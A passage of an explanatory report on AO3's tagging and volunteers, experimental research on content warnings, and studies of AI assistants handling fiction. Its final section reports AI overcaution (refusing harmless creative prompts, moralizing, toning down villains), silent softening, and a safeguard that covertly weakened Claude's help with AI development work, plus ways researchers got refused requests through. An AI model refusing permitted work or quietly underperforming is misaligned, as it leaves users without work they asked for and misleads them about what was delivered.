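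Neither researcher read the stories to check whether the tags were accurate or whether authors had left any out. Readers would need that information to judge how far to trust an exclusion filter, and it also matters to people who train classifiers on AO3's tags.

### The volunteers and their backlog

Bullard put the number of wranglers at about 200 in 2018. The team has probably grown, as AO3 recruits three or four times a year and accepts too many people each time to interview them. OTW's answers of January 2026 describe the workload but don't include a current total. Wranglers must go through their bins at least once every two weeks. Some spend an hour or two a week tidying small fandoms, and others spend ten hours or more on busy ones. One volunteer with several very large fandoms estimated an average of at least five hours. Many prefer not to keep count.

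Applicants must be at least 18, and new volunteers need five hours a week free for training. Most can comfortably handle several fandoms within three and a half months. Large fandoms have teams, while small ones usually have one person, and AO3 keeps a public list of fandoms without a volunteer. The collection is growing quickly. Hill counted 9.7 million works in 2022, just over half of today's total.

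The wranglers are unpaid. Two told Price that they saw the work as a way of giving back to the community, as others do by writing stories, and one was pleased to find a use for years of reading comics. This is only mild evidence that volunteers are content, because Price reached both through OTW, whose communications staff approved the study and relayed the questions and answers. Her sample also didn't include people who had quit from exhaustion. She judged the system successful but under strain.

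Volunteers choose fandoms they enjoy, so how well tags work also varies by fandom. In the January answers, one user described fandom tags that had waited months for a wrangler to make them canonical. The committee advised contacting AO3's support team once a tag had been in use for more than a month.

Tags for general concepts take the longest to become canonical, because the committee usually has to discuss each one first to make sure it is clear and doesn't duplicate an existing tag. A hasty merger would affect stories across the whole site. OTW stopped creating canonical tags of this kind for a time but has since restarted. They include many of the tags a cautious reader would most want to exclude, because distressing subjects such as illness or abuse aren't confined to one fandom. While the committee discusses a tag, readers have to rely on keywords.

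Changes to the wrangling rules go through three phases: discussion, compromise and drafting. One user had been waiting several years for a new policy on grouping related fandoms. The policy had reached the compromise phase by June 2025, but the committee declined to give a date for it.

### The dispute over racism

Many fans of color and their allies have a more basic complaint that better tag wrangling wouldn't settle. Authors must warn about graphic violence or opt out of warnings, but no such rule covers racism. Stanfill (2024), in *The Platformization of Fandom and its Discontents*, argues that the list of compulsory warnings reflects its designers' judgment about which harms readers deserve to be warned about. By the same reasoning, leaving racist stories up favors their writers over the people the stories demean.

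The dispute goes back to 2020, when OTW promised after the murder of George Floyd to address racist harassment and make its projects more welcoming to fans of color. In May 2023, the End OTW Racism campaign pressed it to keep those promises. The campaigners asked for a content policy against stories deliberately used to spread hate and harassment, with an exemption for stories that repeat a stereotype by accident. They also wanted rules against harassment organized on other sites, and a diversity consultant within three to six months.

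Stanfill sympathizes with the campaign but doubts that its demands were as simple as its supporters suggested. Somebody would have to decide which stories were racist enough, or hateful enough in intent, to count. The fans best qualified to judge are often fans of color, who would then spend their free time reading the worst material on the site. A rule about conduct outside the site would be even harder to enforce, because most people in fandom use pseudonyms and volunteers would have to prove that two accounts belonged to the same person.

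A compulsory warning for racism would avoid some of these problems, because the story would stay up and readers could exclude it. But authors and readers would disagree about which stories needed the warning, the same problem that led AO3 to reject one for dubious consent. And if it worked like the four existing warnings, a hostile author could comply by choosing the opt-out label.

OTW (2025) announced in December that it had fulfilled the last of its 2020 promises, and apologized for taking five years. AO3 users can now prevent kudos (the site's equivalent of a "like") and unsolicited gifts from people they have blocked. AO3 also now removes embedded images from comments by visitors without accounts, and has better tools for the volunteers who handle abuse reports. An outside firm audited OTW's culture, and OTW set up a body to handle volunteers' complaints.

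OTW also listed among its achievements that it had reviewed the compulsory warnings and considered new ones. It adopted none and didn't explain why in the announcement. The resulting terms of service renamed one warning and, according to AO3 (2024), didn't change the range of permitted works. The reforms protect people better from each other, and the restarted No Fandom tags may help readers avoid some subjects, but the reforms don't meet the campaign's demand for a policy on abusive stories. OTW can reasonably argue that such a policy would be hard to apply fairly, but after five years it should have told its critics why it had decided against a new warning.

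### The outage as a test of dependence

Stanfill also argues that AO3 has become infrastructure. Its readers attract writers, whose stories attract more readers, and moving elsewhere is difficult, so fans who dislike its rules have little choice but to accept them. The outage in autumn 2026 was an unplanned test of that claim.

On the morning of October 29, the Organization for Transformative Works expected maintenance to take at least 12 hours. By evening it had changed the estimate to two to four weeks. AO3 returned with reduced features after 17 days. According to Minkel, the longest previous outage was thought to be 30 hours, after an attack in 2023. AO3 closed again for about half a day on November 19 for preventive maintenance.

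No stories were lost. OTW also suspended the automatic deletion of drafts, which normally happens after 30 days, until two weeks after the site returned so that writers could save their work. It said it had no reason to believe anyone had taken the user database, but couldn't rule it out. The database contains usernames, email and IP addresses, and scrambled passwords. It has no real names, because AO3 doesn't collect them, and OTW stores donor information separately.

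This was OTW's second known security problem in three months. Have I Been Pwned's *Fanlore Data Breach*, an entry in a public register of leaked accounts, records that in August someone gained access to Fanlore, OTW's wiki, and exposed 145,000 email addresses, as well as usernames and scrambled passwords. Neither OTW nor Have I Been Pwned has publicly connected the two incidents. OTW itself reported the Fanlore breach to the register, and it brought in a security firm after the AO3 incident. Bringing in the firm was sensible, but it also suggests that OTW needed expertise its volunteers couldn't provide.

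Other sites were available throughout. In *Wake Up Call*, Cole (2026) spoke to one author who posted the next chapters on another fiction forum. A second, known as Ren, had two long stories in progress and expected to pause both. She could have posted a new chapter of her 130,000-word Pokémon story on Tumblr, but new readers there would have been unable to read the earlier chapters. Wattpad offered support on social media, but most replies told it to go away.

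These few people chose to talk to a reporter, so their accounts can't show how many writers stopped posting or moved. The accounts do fit Stanfill's argument that the obstacle was less a shortage of places to post than the loss of earlier chapters and established readers. Readers also lost the filters. AO3's database stores the links between tags, so a reader using a shared folder of saved stories couldn't exclude "Child Abuse" and have stories tagged "Abused Children" left out as well.

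## What content warnings do to the people who see them

AO3's labels and filters rest on the idea that readers benefit from knowing what a story contains. Since 2018, psychologists have tested part of that idea in experiments, mostly with warnings on photographs, videos and short texts. The results look bad for warnings, but their implications for an archive depend on the purpose of its warnings.

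A content warning might prepare a reader emotionally, so that a violent scene upsets her less. It might also help her avoid a story, or find one if she loves tragedies and searches for "Major Character Death". Or it might let her make an informed choice, whatever she decides. A warning can fail at one of these and succeed at another. If a reader sees a warning for graphic violence, reads the story anyway and is as shaken as she would have been without it, the warning hasn't prepared her or kept her away, but it has let her make an informed choice.

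The main purpose of a content warning varies by field. *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings* (Charles, Hare-Duke and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 136 documents from 32 countries. In the arts, where a work may deliberately provoke its audience, warnings mainly inform people so they can decide for themselves. Health professionals have more responsibility to prevent distress in people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), so their warnings tend to say less, in case the warning itself is upsetting. AO3 is closer to the arts, but most of the experiments test warnings by the standards of health care.

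The experiments also use a narrower kind of warning. Gainsburg and Earl (2018), in *Trigger warnings as an interpersonal emotion-regulation tool*, define a trigger warning as a warning to expect a negative emotional response, whether or not it names the subject. AO3's four warnings name a subject, with no indication of how the reader might feel.

### The 2023 meta-analysis

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of 12 separate studies of warnings. The three researchers wrote for Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes open debate in universities, that the studies had over 7,000 participants in total.

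The table gives the results for each outcome. The numbers of studies come from APS's *Caution*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the published article. The effect sizes come from Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, an Australian suicide-prevention website's summary of the 2022 preprint, so the published figures may differ slightly.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect size (*d*) | Confidence interval |
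|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety after the warning but before the content | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing the content | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance of the content | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension of a text | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The effect size *d* is the average difference between people who saw a warning and people who didn't, measured in standard deviations. If anxiety scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 means the average warned person was more anxious beforehand than about two thirds of unwarned people. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be anywhere from barely noticeable to fairly large.

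The estimate for distress is much more precise. Warned and unwarned people felt almost equally bad after seeing the content, and even the largest effects within the interval are too small to matter much to a reader. This is the strongest finding in the literature, and it is strong evidence against the idea that warnings prepare people emotionally. The comprehension result matters more to teachers than to people reading for pleasure.

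The evidence on whether warnings lead people to avoid material is less settled. The interval includes a small effect, and Bridgland and colleagues describe the findings as mixed, with warnings either making no difference to whether people engaged with the material or, in some circumstances, making them more likely to.

Of the 144 effect sizes, 142 came from samples that included trauma survivors, the group warnings are often meant for, and some studies recruited only survivors. Most samples were mixed, though, so a benefit for a small group could fail to show up in the average.

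The studies in the meta-analysis focused on adults, and most consisted of a single session, according to *Trigger warnings*, a commentary on The Mental Elf by three youth suicide prevention researchers. The meta-analysis also didn't count general ratings such as PG-13 as trigger warnings. Its results therefore don't directly show how AO3's five ratings affect readers, or how warnings affect children or people who have used the same tags for years.

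### Preparing people for distress

One experiment did find a small emotional benefit. Gainsburg and Earl recruited 979 people online to read an essay involving domestic violence. One group saw only the title, another also saw a warning that the article contained "distressing content", and a third saw a warning that named domestic violence. Participants rated how they expected to feel and, after reading, how they had felt. The researchers combined unpleasantness and intensity into one score, where higher meant worse.

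Before reading, the average score was 1.75 without a warning, 4.79 with the general warning and 9.00 with the specific one. After reading, the pattern reversed slightly, and people in the warned groups reported feeling about 2 points better than people who had seen only the title. That difference is at the edge of statistical significance. The essay came in two versions, and people who read the more severe one scored about 8 points worse than people who read the milder one, so toning down the scene would have reduced distress about four times as much as adding a warning.

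Most other studies have found no benefit. *A nervous wait* (2023) describes three experiments on the screens Instagram places over some pictures, which blur the image and display a short warning. In the second, 203 people scrolled through an imitation of Instagram and could not uncover any pictures. Half saw the usual screens, and half saw plain gray rectangles. The third compared people who saw negative images with and without a screen first. Across the three experiments, anxiety rose when people saw the warning screens, whether or not they saw the pictures underneath, and the screens did not make the pictures less upsetting.

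The wording of a warning may affect people after the film or story ends. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) reports an experiment in which 143 healthy adults watched a 12-minute film containing physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. One group first read a detailed warning that described the violence and mentioned possible reactions, such as anxiety or unwanted memories. A second group read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw an ordinary age notice. All three groups were about equally anxious afterwards. But over the next three days, people who had read the vague warning recorded more unwanted memories of the film than people who had read the detailed one. The group with the age notice showed no such increase.

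The researchers suspect that a vague warning makes people look out for a threat they can't identify, and that this makes the film's images come back more easily. *How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract covering two studies, concludes that warnings are most beneficial when they specify the content and outline likely reactions. "Beneficial" seems too strong, because in the experiment Setionago describes, the detailed warning did better than the vague one, but she reports no advantage over the age notice.

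The result is still a reason to be wary of vague labels. AO3's "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings" also signals a possible threat without naming it, but the comparison is loose. The label means that the author has declined to be specific, not that readers will be distressed, and readers can pick another story. An assistant that put "this may be upsetting" above every dark scene would be closer to the experiment.

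Warning screens seem to help more when they also tell people how to manage their emotions. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025) reports two experiments. In the first, participants learned to distract themselves and to reinterpret what they saw, then viewed negative images behind screens, some of which told them to use one of these techniques. They reported less distress after screens with instructions than after screens without them. In the second, participants randomly assigned to receive distraction instructions reported less distress than those who received none.

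That is encouraging for social media, where a disturbing photograph may appear between two holiday pictures. It suits fiction less well, because the author often intended some distress and the reader wanted it. A reader who distracts herself from the death scene in a tragedy feels better partly because she has stopped reading properly.

### Curiosity and avoidance

People often look at what a warning covers. Flinders University's press release *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* reports that nearly 90% of young people in a study looked at content despite a warning. For one week, the study's 261 participants, aged 17 to 25, kept a daily record of the warnings they saw on social media.

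The "nearly 90%" figure is easy to misread. Dolan (2025) reports in *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* that nearly half of the participants saw at least one warning, so the figure describes at most about 130 people. They saw about four warnings each on average. Around 11% of them consistently avoided the content, and more than a third always looked. "Nearly 90%" therefore appears to count everyone except the consistent avoiders, including a person who skipped three posts and opened a fourth.

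The figure is a percentage of people, so it doesn't mean that people opened nine out of ten warned posts. Roughly half of those who saw warnings must have looked at some posts and skipped others, as one would expect from people using warnings to choose. But most leaned heavily toward looking, and more than half gave curiosity as their main reason. Some of the posts they skipped were on subjects they preferred not to see, such as cruelty to animals.

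The diary study didn't include unwarned posts for comparison, so it can't show whether warnings made people more or less likely to look. It did find that people with more symptoms of PTSD, depression or anxiety were no more likely than others to avoid warned content. This is a problem for anyone who relies on warnings to protect vulnerable people, who may not use them.

Victoria Bridgland, who led the study, plausibly argues that people look out of curiosity, because short warnings, sometimes just "TW", give them too little information about the content. If she is right, naming the subject should make people less tempted to look.

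According to *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024), people view negative images less often when the screen describes what is behind it. The study's own experiments tested whether the descriptions upset people. Detailed descriptions made people more anxious than ordinary screens did, but brief ones didn't. In a second experiment with a single screen, most people uncovered the image whether or not the screen had a brief description, and they found the image about equally distressing either way.

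The detailed descriptions did badly here, but the detailed warning did comparatively well in the film experiment. Both results could be right, because one study measured anxiety at the screen and the other measured memories over several days. A brief label that names the subject, about the length of a typical AO3 tag, avoids both problems.

Average rates of looking can also hide two different groups. In the first experiment in *A nervous wait*, 263 people scrolled through the imitation feed for five minutes and could uncover any screened picture they liked. On average, they uncovered 70.7% of the screened pictures, but 51.7% of participants uncovered every one, which means that the others uncovered only about 39% on average.

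The experiment also shows that hiding something until a person asks for it can reduce how much of it people see, even if a warning printed above visible content doesn't. Participants left about three in ten of the negative pictures covered, whereas they would have seen all of them without the screens. Haste may explain some of this, since a few participants clicked through very quickly.

Fiction readers may also seldom avoid distressing material when offered an alternative. Kimble, Flack and colleagues (2021), in *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, gave 319 undergraduates a passage from Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye* that describes physical and sexual assault. The instructions offered an equally long passage from the same book with nothing that people would generally find triggering. More than 96% read the original passage. Students who had been assaulted reported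 no more distress than others. Students with more PTSD symptoms reported more distress, but two weeks later the passage had not made their symptoms worse.

Of these studies, this one is the closest to AO3's subject matter, but its participants were students attending a psychology session for course credit. They had to read for about the same length of time whichever passage they chose, and the alternative was at the back of an envelope. Every student assigned to the distressing passage received the same offer, so Kimble and colleagues can't tell what effect the offer had.

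Some people do learn to use warnings to avoid content. In *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content*, an interview study, one participant described scrolling past posts with warnings about pictures of self-harm, though until about a year earlier they would have looked. A half-hour experiment would show only whether this person looked at the time, not that their behavior had changed.

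### Choosing from a list

Defenders of AO3 can reply that these studies test the wrong situation. On Instagram, a warning appears when the viewer has already reached the picture and must either look at it or wonder what it was. An AO3 reader sees tags while choosing among hundreds of stories. She can skip one and lose very little, or use the site's exclusion filters to remove stories with certain tags from the list.

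Gainsburg and Earl tested whether a warning affects which video people choose to watch. They asked 276 people to choose between two invented video titles, which earlier volunteers had rated as similarly appealing. One title carried a warning about "distressing content", and the researchers varied which one. The video with the warning was chosen by 44% of participants. If the warning had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. People who believed that warnings protect others, rather than coddle them, were more likely to avoid the video with the warning.

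*Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023), the British Psychological Society's summary of the meta-analysis, mentions another experiment with the opposite result, in which people picked articles with trigger warnings more often than articles without them. Two experiments with opposite results are a weak basis for any claim about lists.

Neither result transfers easily to AO3. In the video experiment, the warning didn't say what was distressing, participants had only two options, and nobody watched the video they chose. A tag such as "Child Abuse" tells readers much more, and they come to the site with their own tastes. The evidence that brief descriptions reduce viewing suggests that specific tags should have more effect than vague warnings. Because of these differences, experiments on warning screens can't show that tags fail, though the differences aren't evidence that tags work.

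Studies that measure only average avoidance can also miss a label's usefulness. Suppose 50 of 100 readers would open a certain story if it had no tags. The author tags it as a tragedy. Ten of the 50 stay away, and ten readers who would have ignored it open it because they like tragedies. The story still has 50 readers, so the tag's measured effect on avoidance is zero, even though it helped the 20 people whose choice it changed.

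People expect to react to warnings in opposite ways. Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, surveyed 205 students in Germany. Of the 198 whose answers they analyzed, 48% thought a warning would make them avoid the content, and 22% thought it would draw them toward it. These are predictions about their own behavior, and experiments suggest that far fewer than 48% would actually stay away. Drawing people toward content isn't always a failure, because tags on a fiction archive are meant to help readers find content as well as avoid it.

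### What AO3's likes reveal about labels

The largest dataset on how readers respond to labeled stories comes from AO3. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) recorded which registered users had given kudos to which works. They collected the data between March and May 2024 and replaced the usernames with numbers. The dataset covers 306,111 works, about 1.3 million users and 45.9 million kudos. They labeled the works using an earlier project that had sorted authors' free-form tags into 36 categories of sensitive content.

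The average work had 150 kudos from identifiable users. For the ten most common labels, the researchers tested whether works with the label had more or fewer kudos than would be expected by chance. Five of the ten show the range:

| Label | Works with the label | Difference in kudos |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 174,391 | +34.9 |
| Abuse | 32,111 | +24.0 |
| Violence | 42,084 | +1.5 (not significant) |
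| Blood and gore | 19,299 | −22.9 |
| Death | 36,123 | −40.0 |

Labels for sensitive content don't repel AO3's readers in general. The pornography label appears on 57% of the works in the dataset, and those works are more popular than the rest. Many readers presumably use such labels to find stories. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a story's fandom, length and quality also affect how many people like it, and nobody ran an experiment that removed the labels from some of the stories.

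The result for death is harder to interpret. Readers may see the label and stay away, which would mean it works as a warning, or they may read to the end, feel miserable and leave without giving kudos. Kovacs and colleagues also collected the number of times people opened each work, and comparing those counts by label could help. The first explanation would be more likely if stories about death had few visits, and the second if they had plenty of visits but few kudos. Even then, the data wouldn't show how many people had seen the story in a list and decided against it.

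A missing like may mean that the reader excluded the tag, noticed the story and skipped it, opened it and hated it, enjoyed it without saying so, or never came across it. The dataset doesn't distinguish these cases. It also leaves out kudos from visitors without accounts, which make up much of the difference between the 150 identifiable kudos per work and the full average of 266. If people prefer to like explicit stories anonymously, the table understates how popular those stories are. The dataset also omits works with fewer than three identifiable kudos, some of which may have had so few because their labels kept readers away.

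The researchers built the dataset to study recommendation algorithms. They compared how often a label appeared in a user's top recommendations with how often it appeared in the works that user had given kudos. If 20% of the works a user has given kudos carry the death label, but only 10% of her recommendations do, the label's "amplification" is −50%. On the AO3 data, an algorithm that learned users' tastes amplified labels less than algorithms that recommended popular or random works.

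This is a useful way to measure exposure, but it can't distinguish unwanted exposure, because the dataset doesn't record what each reader wanted to avoid. A recommended tragedy that annoys one reader may be what another was hoping for. Kovacs and colleagues leave models of what people dislike, and better user controls, to future research.

### Whether people make better choices

Of the functions of content warnings, the experiments cast the least doubt on informed choice. An accurate label that names a subject gives the reader information she didn't have, even if she then reads the story and finds it upsetting. A vague warning gives her much less, and a wrong one can mislead her.

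People seem to value the information. In the German survey, 83% of students said that instructors should give warnings before potentially upsetting material, yet 60% expected a warning to make them feel worse before they saw it, which is what the meta-analysis found. These views are consistent, since a person can accept brief unease in exchange for knowing what is coming. Sevincer and colleagues call the combination perhaps paradoxical and attribute some of the support to mistaken beliefs about what warnings do. Many students did hold such beliefs, with 31% thinking a warning would soften their own reaction.

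The Mental Elf likewise reports that many young people have told its three contributors they find warnings helpful and want them before content about self-harm or suicide. The contributors call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns real people's posts more than fiction. Still, it suggests that researchers who measure only distress and avoidance may be missing what users like about warnings.

Participants in the wording experiment reported a strong sense of respect and autonomy, but people who saw only the age notice felt respected too. The warnings therefore can't explain that feeling, though Setionago takes it as a sign that people appreciate warnings.

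Testing whether labels improve choices would require a different kind of study. Researchers could ask readers what they wanted to find or avoid, let them choose from lists with and without tags, and ask afterwards whether they were glad they had read the stories they chose. Measures of anxiety can't answer that question, because a reader may be glad to have read a story that upset her.

### The unmeasured effect of saved filters

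Unlike the warnings in these experiments, a saved filter requires only one decision, which the reader probably makes when she is calm. Afterwards the filtered stories don't appear, so she doesn't have to keep resisting the curiosity that a warning or blurred picture provokes. If curiosity is the main reason that warnings fail to keep people away, a saved filter should do better. The same reasoning applies to a content setting that stops an assistant from adding certain themes to a story.

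This remains a prediction, because none of the experiments described above gave people a saved filter and counted how much unwanted material they then saw. The meta-analysis covers warnings that people saw before viewing something, and the AO3 dataset has no record of anyone's filters. The poor results for warnings are therefore no reason to assume that filters fail too.

A platform could test whether saved exclusions work by offering the feature to a random half of interested users first. This would be difficult on AO3, which had no saved exclusions as of June 2025. Researchers would have to ask both groups about the stories they opened, because counting labels would miss any story whose author hadn't tagged it. They would also need to count the acceptable stories that the filter hid and record how often people switched it off, since a reader who is curious enough can always do that.

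## What refusing fiction costs writers

A content warning leaves the story available, whether or not it helps anyone. When an AI assistant refuses a scene or tones it down, the writer doesn't get the story she asked for. Researchers have documented this since 2023, but the models have changed so much that the early studies mostly no longer apply to current ones.

### Writers and comedians in 2023

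For *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models*, Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 emerging writers with formal training, such as a master's degree in creative writing. The writers produced 30 stories with GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. For each story, the writer supplied a plot, GPT-3.5 wrote a draft, and the writer revised it with the help of a chat window. The writers then answered a survey.

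The model refused some writers' requests outright. One writer asked for more detail in a sex scene, and the model declined because the description might offend some readers. Another asked for a description of the apartment of a "man-hating feminist lesbian artist". The model objected to stereotyping and described a room with colorful tapestries instead.

The writers also complained about moralizing. In one story, GPT-3.5 gave an attacking alligator a look of sadness and regret, and the writer had to ask for alligators that were "unreadable and neutral". Several said that the model kept steering their plots toward a happy ending or a lesson. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that safety training was partly responsible. That is plausible for the refusals but less clear for the endings. The same writers found the model's work repetitive and full of clichés, so it may have produced happy endings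 because they were the most predictable.

For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love and colleagues held three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. The comedians wrote with ChatGPT or Google's Bard for about 45 minutes, filled in questionnaires and discussed the experience in focus groups. All of them already used AI in their work, so they were probably more open to it than most comedians. Even so, they gave the tools an average of 54.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of creative support, where 50 counts as mediocre.

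The comedians objected to the safety filters mainly because they took away control over their own editing. A comedian may start with a joke that is cruel or tasteless and revise it until it works. One participant said the models began this editing "before you have a chance to explore". Another thought that if filters were necessary, "the opportunity to set the filters should still be at the performers' end", in effect a request for a content setting. A third, who writes dark material, said the model had apparently treated the jokes as a sign of suicidal intent and stopped producing anything.

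These studies show what bothered 37 people, but not how often a typical writer would run into the same problems.

### The television-script audit

In late 2023, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues tested OpenAI's filters on a much larger scale for *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (2024). They collected 3,309 synopses of the 1,392 episodes in the first seasons of 100 popular US television shows. Some synopses were a sentence long and others went scene by scene. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a script from each synopsis, then ran the scripts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that checks text for 11 kinds of prohibited content, including violence and self-harm. They also checked real scripts from 81 of the shows.

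| Source of the scripts | Scripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real television scripts | 81 | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |

Violence was the most common reason for flagging. The classifier flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG (unsuitable for younger children) and 71% of those rated TV-14. OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13, so its classifier flagged stories that broadcasters considered suitable for many of its youngest users.

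Generated scripts also received more flags when the original show had a higher age rating, but genre mattered more. In a statistical model of the GPT-3.5 scripts, a one-step increase in age rating raised the chance of a flag by about 4 percentage points, compared with 17 for crime and 26 for drama.

The 69% figure is not a refusal rate, because ChatGPT didn't hide all flagged text at the time. It either left the text readable with an orange notice or hid it behind a red one, and the classifier's output didn't show which would happen. The orange notice was a label of sorts, but an unhelpful one, because it mentioned a possible policy violation without naming the subject.

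The figures also don't show that the models wrote much tamer scripts than people do. The real scripts averaged about 11,700 words, while the generated ones were roughly 600 words long in early tests, so a real script had far more room for a violent scene.

Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024) reports that the researchers originally wanted to judge the quality of AI scripts, but in many cases the model refused outright to write one. OpenAI replaced the classifier within weeks of the audit, and the old version appears to be unavailable, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

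### What current models refuse

Models now seldom refuse to discuss difficult subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie et al., 2025) reports refusal rates of 1.2% to 3.9% when models were asked to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. The study also found unannounced changes, such as a jump in GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel in August 2025. A writer's request that worked in July could therefore fail in August without explanation.

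Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models 40,800 questions about 400 books and received 30 refusals, or 0.07%. The models used cautionary phrases such as "mature content" 8 to 15 percentage points more often for the half of the books that had faced formal challenges in American schools or libraries. So when models discuss existing books, they already warn instead of refusing. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found in August that six models had almost stopped failing the older tests of over-refusal.

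Repeating an encyclopedia or describing a published novel is an easier case than writing a new violent scene. The closest recent evidence on creative work is *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, October 2026), a benchmark for people who design interactive stories. It reports that OpenAI's image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four of several dozen harmless prompts, which asked for puzzles, game rules and a plot progression. The safety filter classified them as "violative cyber content", and did so again when the researchers retried them.

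Across the models they tested, the researchers got some refused requests through by repeating them and others by stating that the content was fictitious. Fable 5 still ranked second overall in the benchmark, so the filter was blocking output from one of the most capable tools available. A setting that allowed violence or sex in fiction wouldn't have helped these designers, because the filter screened for cyberattacks.

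In the benchmark, a model also declined to invent details when researchers asked about a game character's childhood fear of bananas. They solved this by telling the model that it was a narrative designer making things up. The refusal looks more like a habit of factual accuracy applied to fiction than a safety rule.

Filters can also block fictional material on a much larger scale. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) hid logic puzzles in invented letters, receipts and logbooks, and gave 600 of them to 25 models. Anthropic's filters blocked 585 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1, 206 by Fable 5, 176 by Opus 5 and 155 by Sonnet 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600, as did several models from other companies. Opus 5 refused all 120 versions in formal notation but accepted some of those in prose, which suggests that the format was at least partly responsible. Few novelists send an assistant anything like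 these puzzles, so the figures don't predict how often a novelist would be refused.

The numbers are also small for literary criticism. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) counted 41 blank answers among 4,012, and the reasons for them aren't fully clear from its records. Some models also refused explicitly, in one case citing sexual content. None of these studies gives a refusal rate for the scenes that AO3's warnings cover, such as graphic violence or rape, so the size of the problem for writers of dark fiction is unknown.

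Some new refusals concern style rather than dark themes. In July 2026, ChatGPT began declining to write in the exact style of famous authors, living or dead (Moon, 2026, *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*). Asked for an opening scene in the manner of Stephen King, it offers an original piece built on "small-town dread" (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*). OpenAI faces several copyright lawsuits, which probably explain the change. Some writers in the 2023 study had enjoyed this kind of imitation. Labels can't resolve the dispute because the person likely to object is the imitated author, not a reader who wants to avoid something.

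### Silent softening

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which examined refusals of harmful requests, reports that newer models tend to give reasons when they refuse, whereas older ones often repeated a stock sentence. A count of refusals leaves out scenes that an assistant softens without saying so.

Counting only outright refusals can miss many partial ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) found a refusal rate of 31.5% on biology prompts, or 47.3% with partial answers included. Fiction is harder to score because there is no complete version of the scene to compare the response with.

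In the television audit, GPT-4 may have softened some of the material. OpenAI's classifier flagged the most detailed synopses more often than it flagged the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them. GPT-4 had therefore probably left out some of the objectionable material, though a short script has to leave out a lot anyway.

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested softening more directly. They told models to perform as expert actors and play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model then deducted points for each inconsistency with the character's personality.

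| Type of character | Average score | Share of the larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 46.3% |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 27.5% |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.6% |

The models did worst with traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful", and often replaced a villain's scheming with crude aggression. A novelist could end up with a villain who is too openly aggressive to deceive the other characters.

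Yi and colleagues attribute the drop in quality to safety training. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) traces it further back, to the human writing that models learn from, where most stories have prosocial values. The last column of the table is weak evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. Villains are rare in the collection the test characters came from, but egoists are slightly more common than paragons, and the largest drop in quality comes at the egoists. The evidence is weak because the collection isn't a sample of the models' training text. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would be a better test.

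*Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (Li, Qu and Chang, 2026) reports that in 24 writing sessions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash added unrequested moral lessons in six and tried to tone down the language or emotion in five. Five of the six moralizing sessions were about harmless subjects such as making breakfast, and only one came from the sessions about a serial killer, a narcissist or a virus. If safety training made the model moralize simply in response to dark themes, one would expect most of the moralizing to occur in the sessions with dark subjects.

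The sample is tiny, and the three researchers did all the scoring themselves and often disagreed about what counted as moralizing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.45 for moralizing and 0.63 for toning down. If people who settled on a definition together agree only this closely, a large automated count of softened scenes would be hard to trust.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes an Anthropic safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective at certain AI development work without the user's knowledge. The company made the safeguard visible after an outcry in June 2026, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." The objection to hidden limits also applies to fiction. A novelist who knows that the assistant has cut something can write it herself or go elsewhere,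 so a provider that won't write a scene in full should at least say so.

### Who bears the cost

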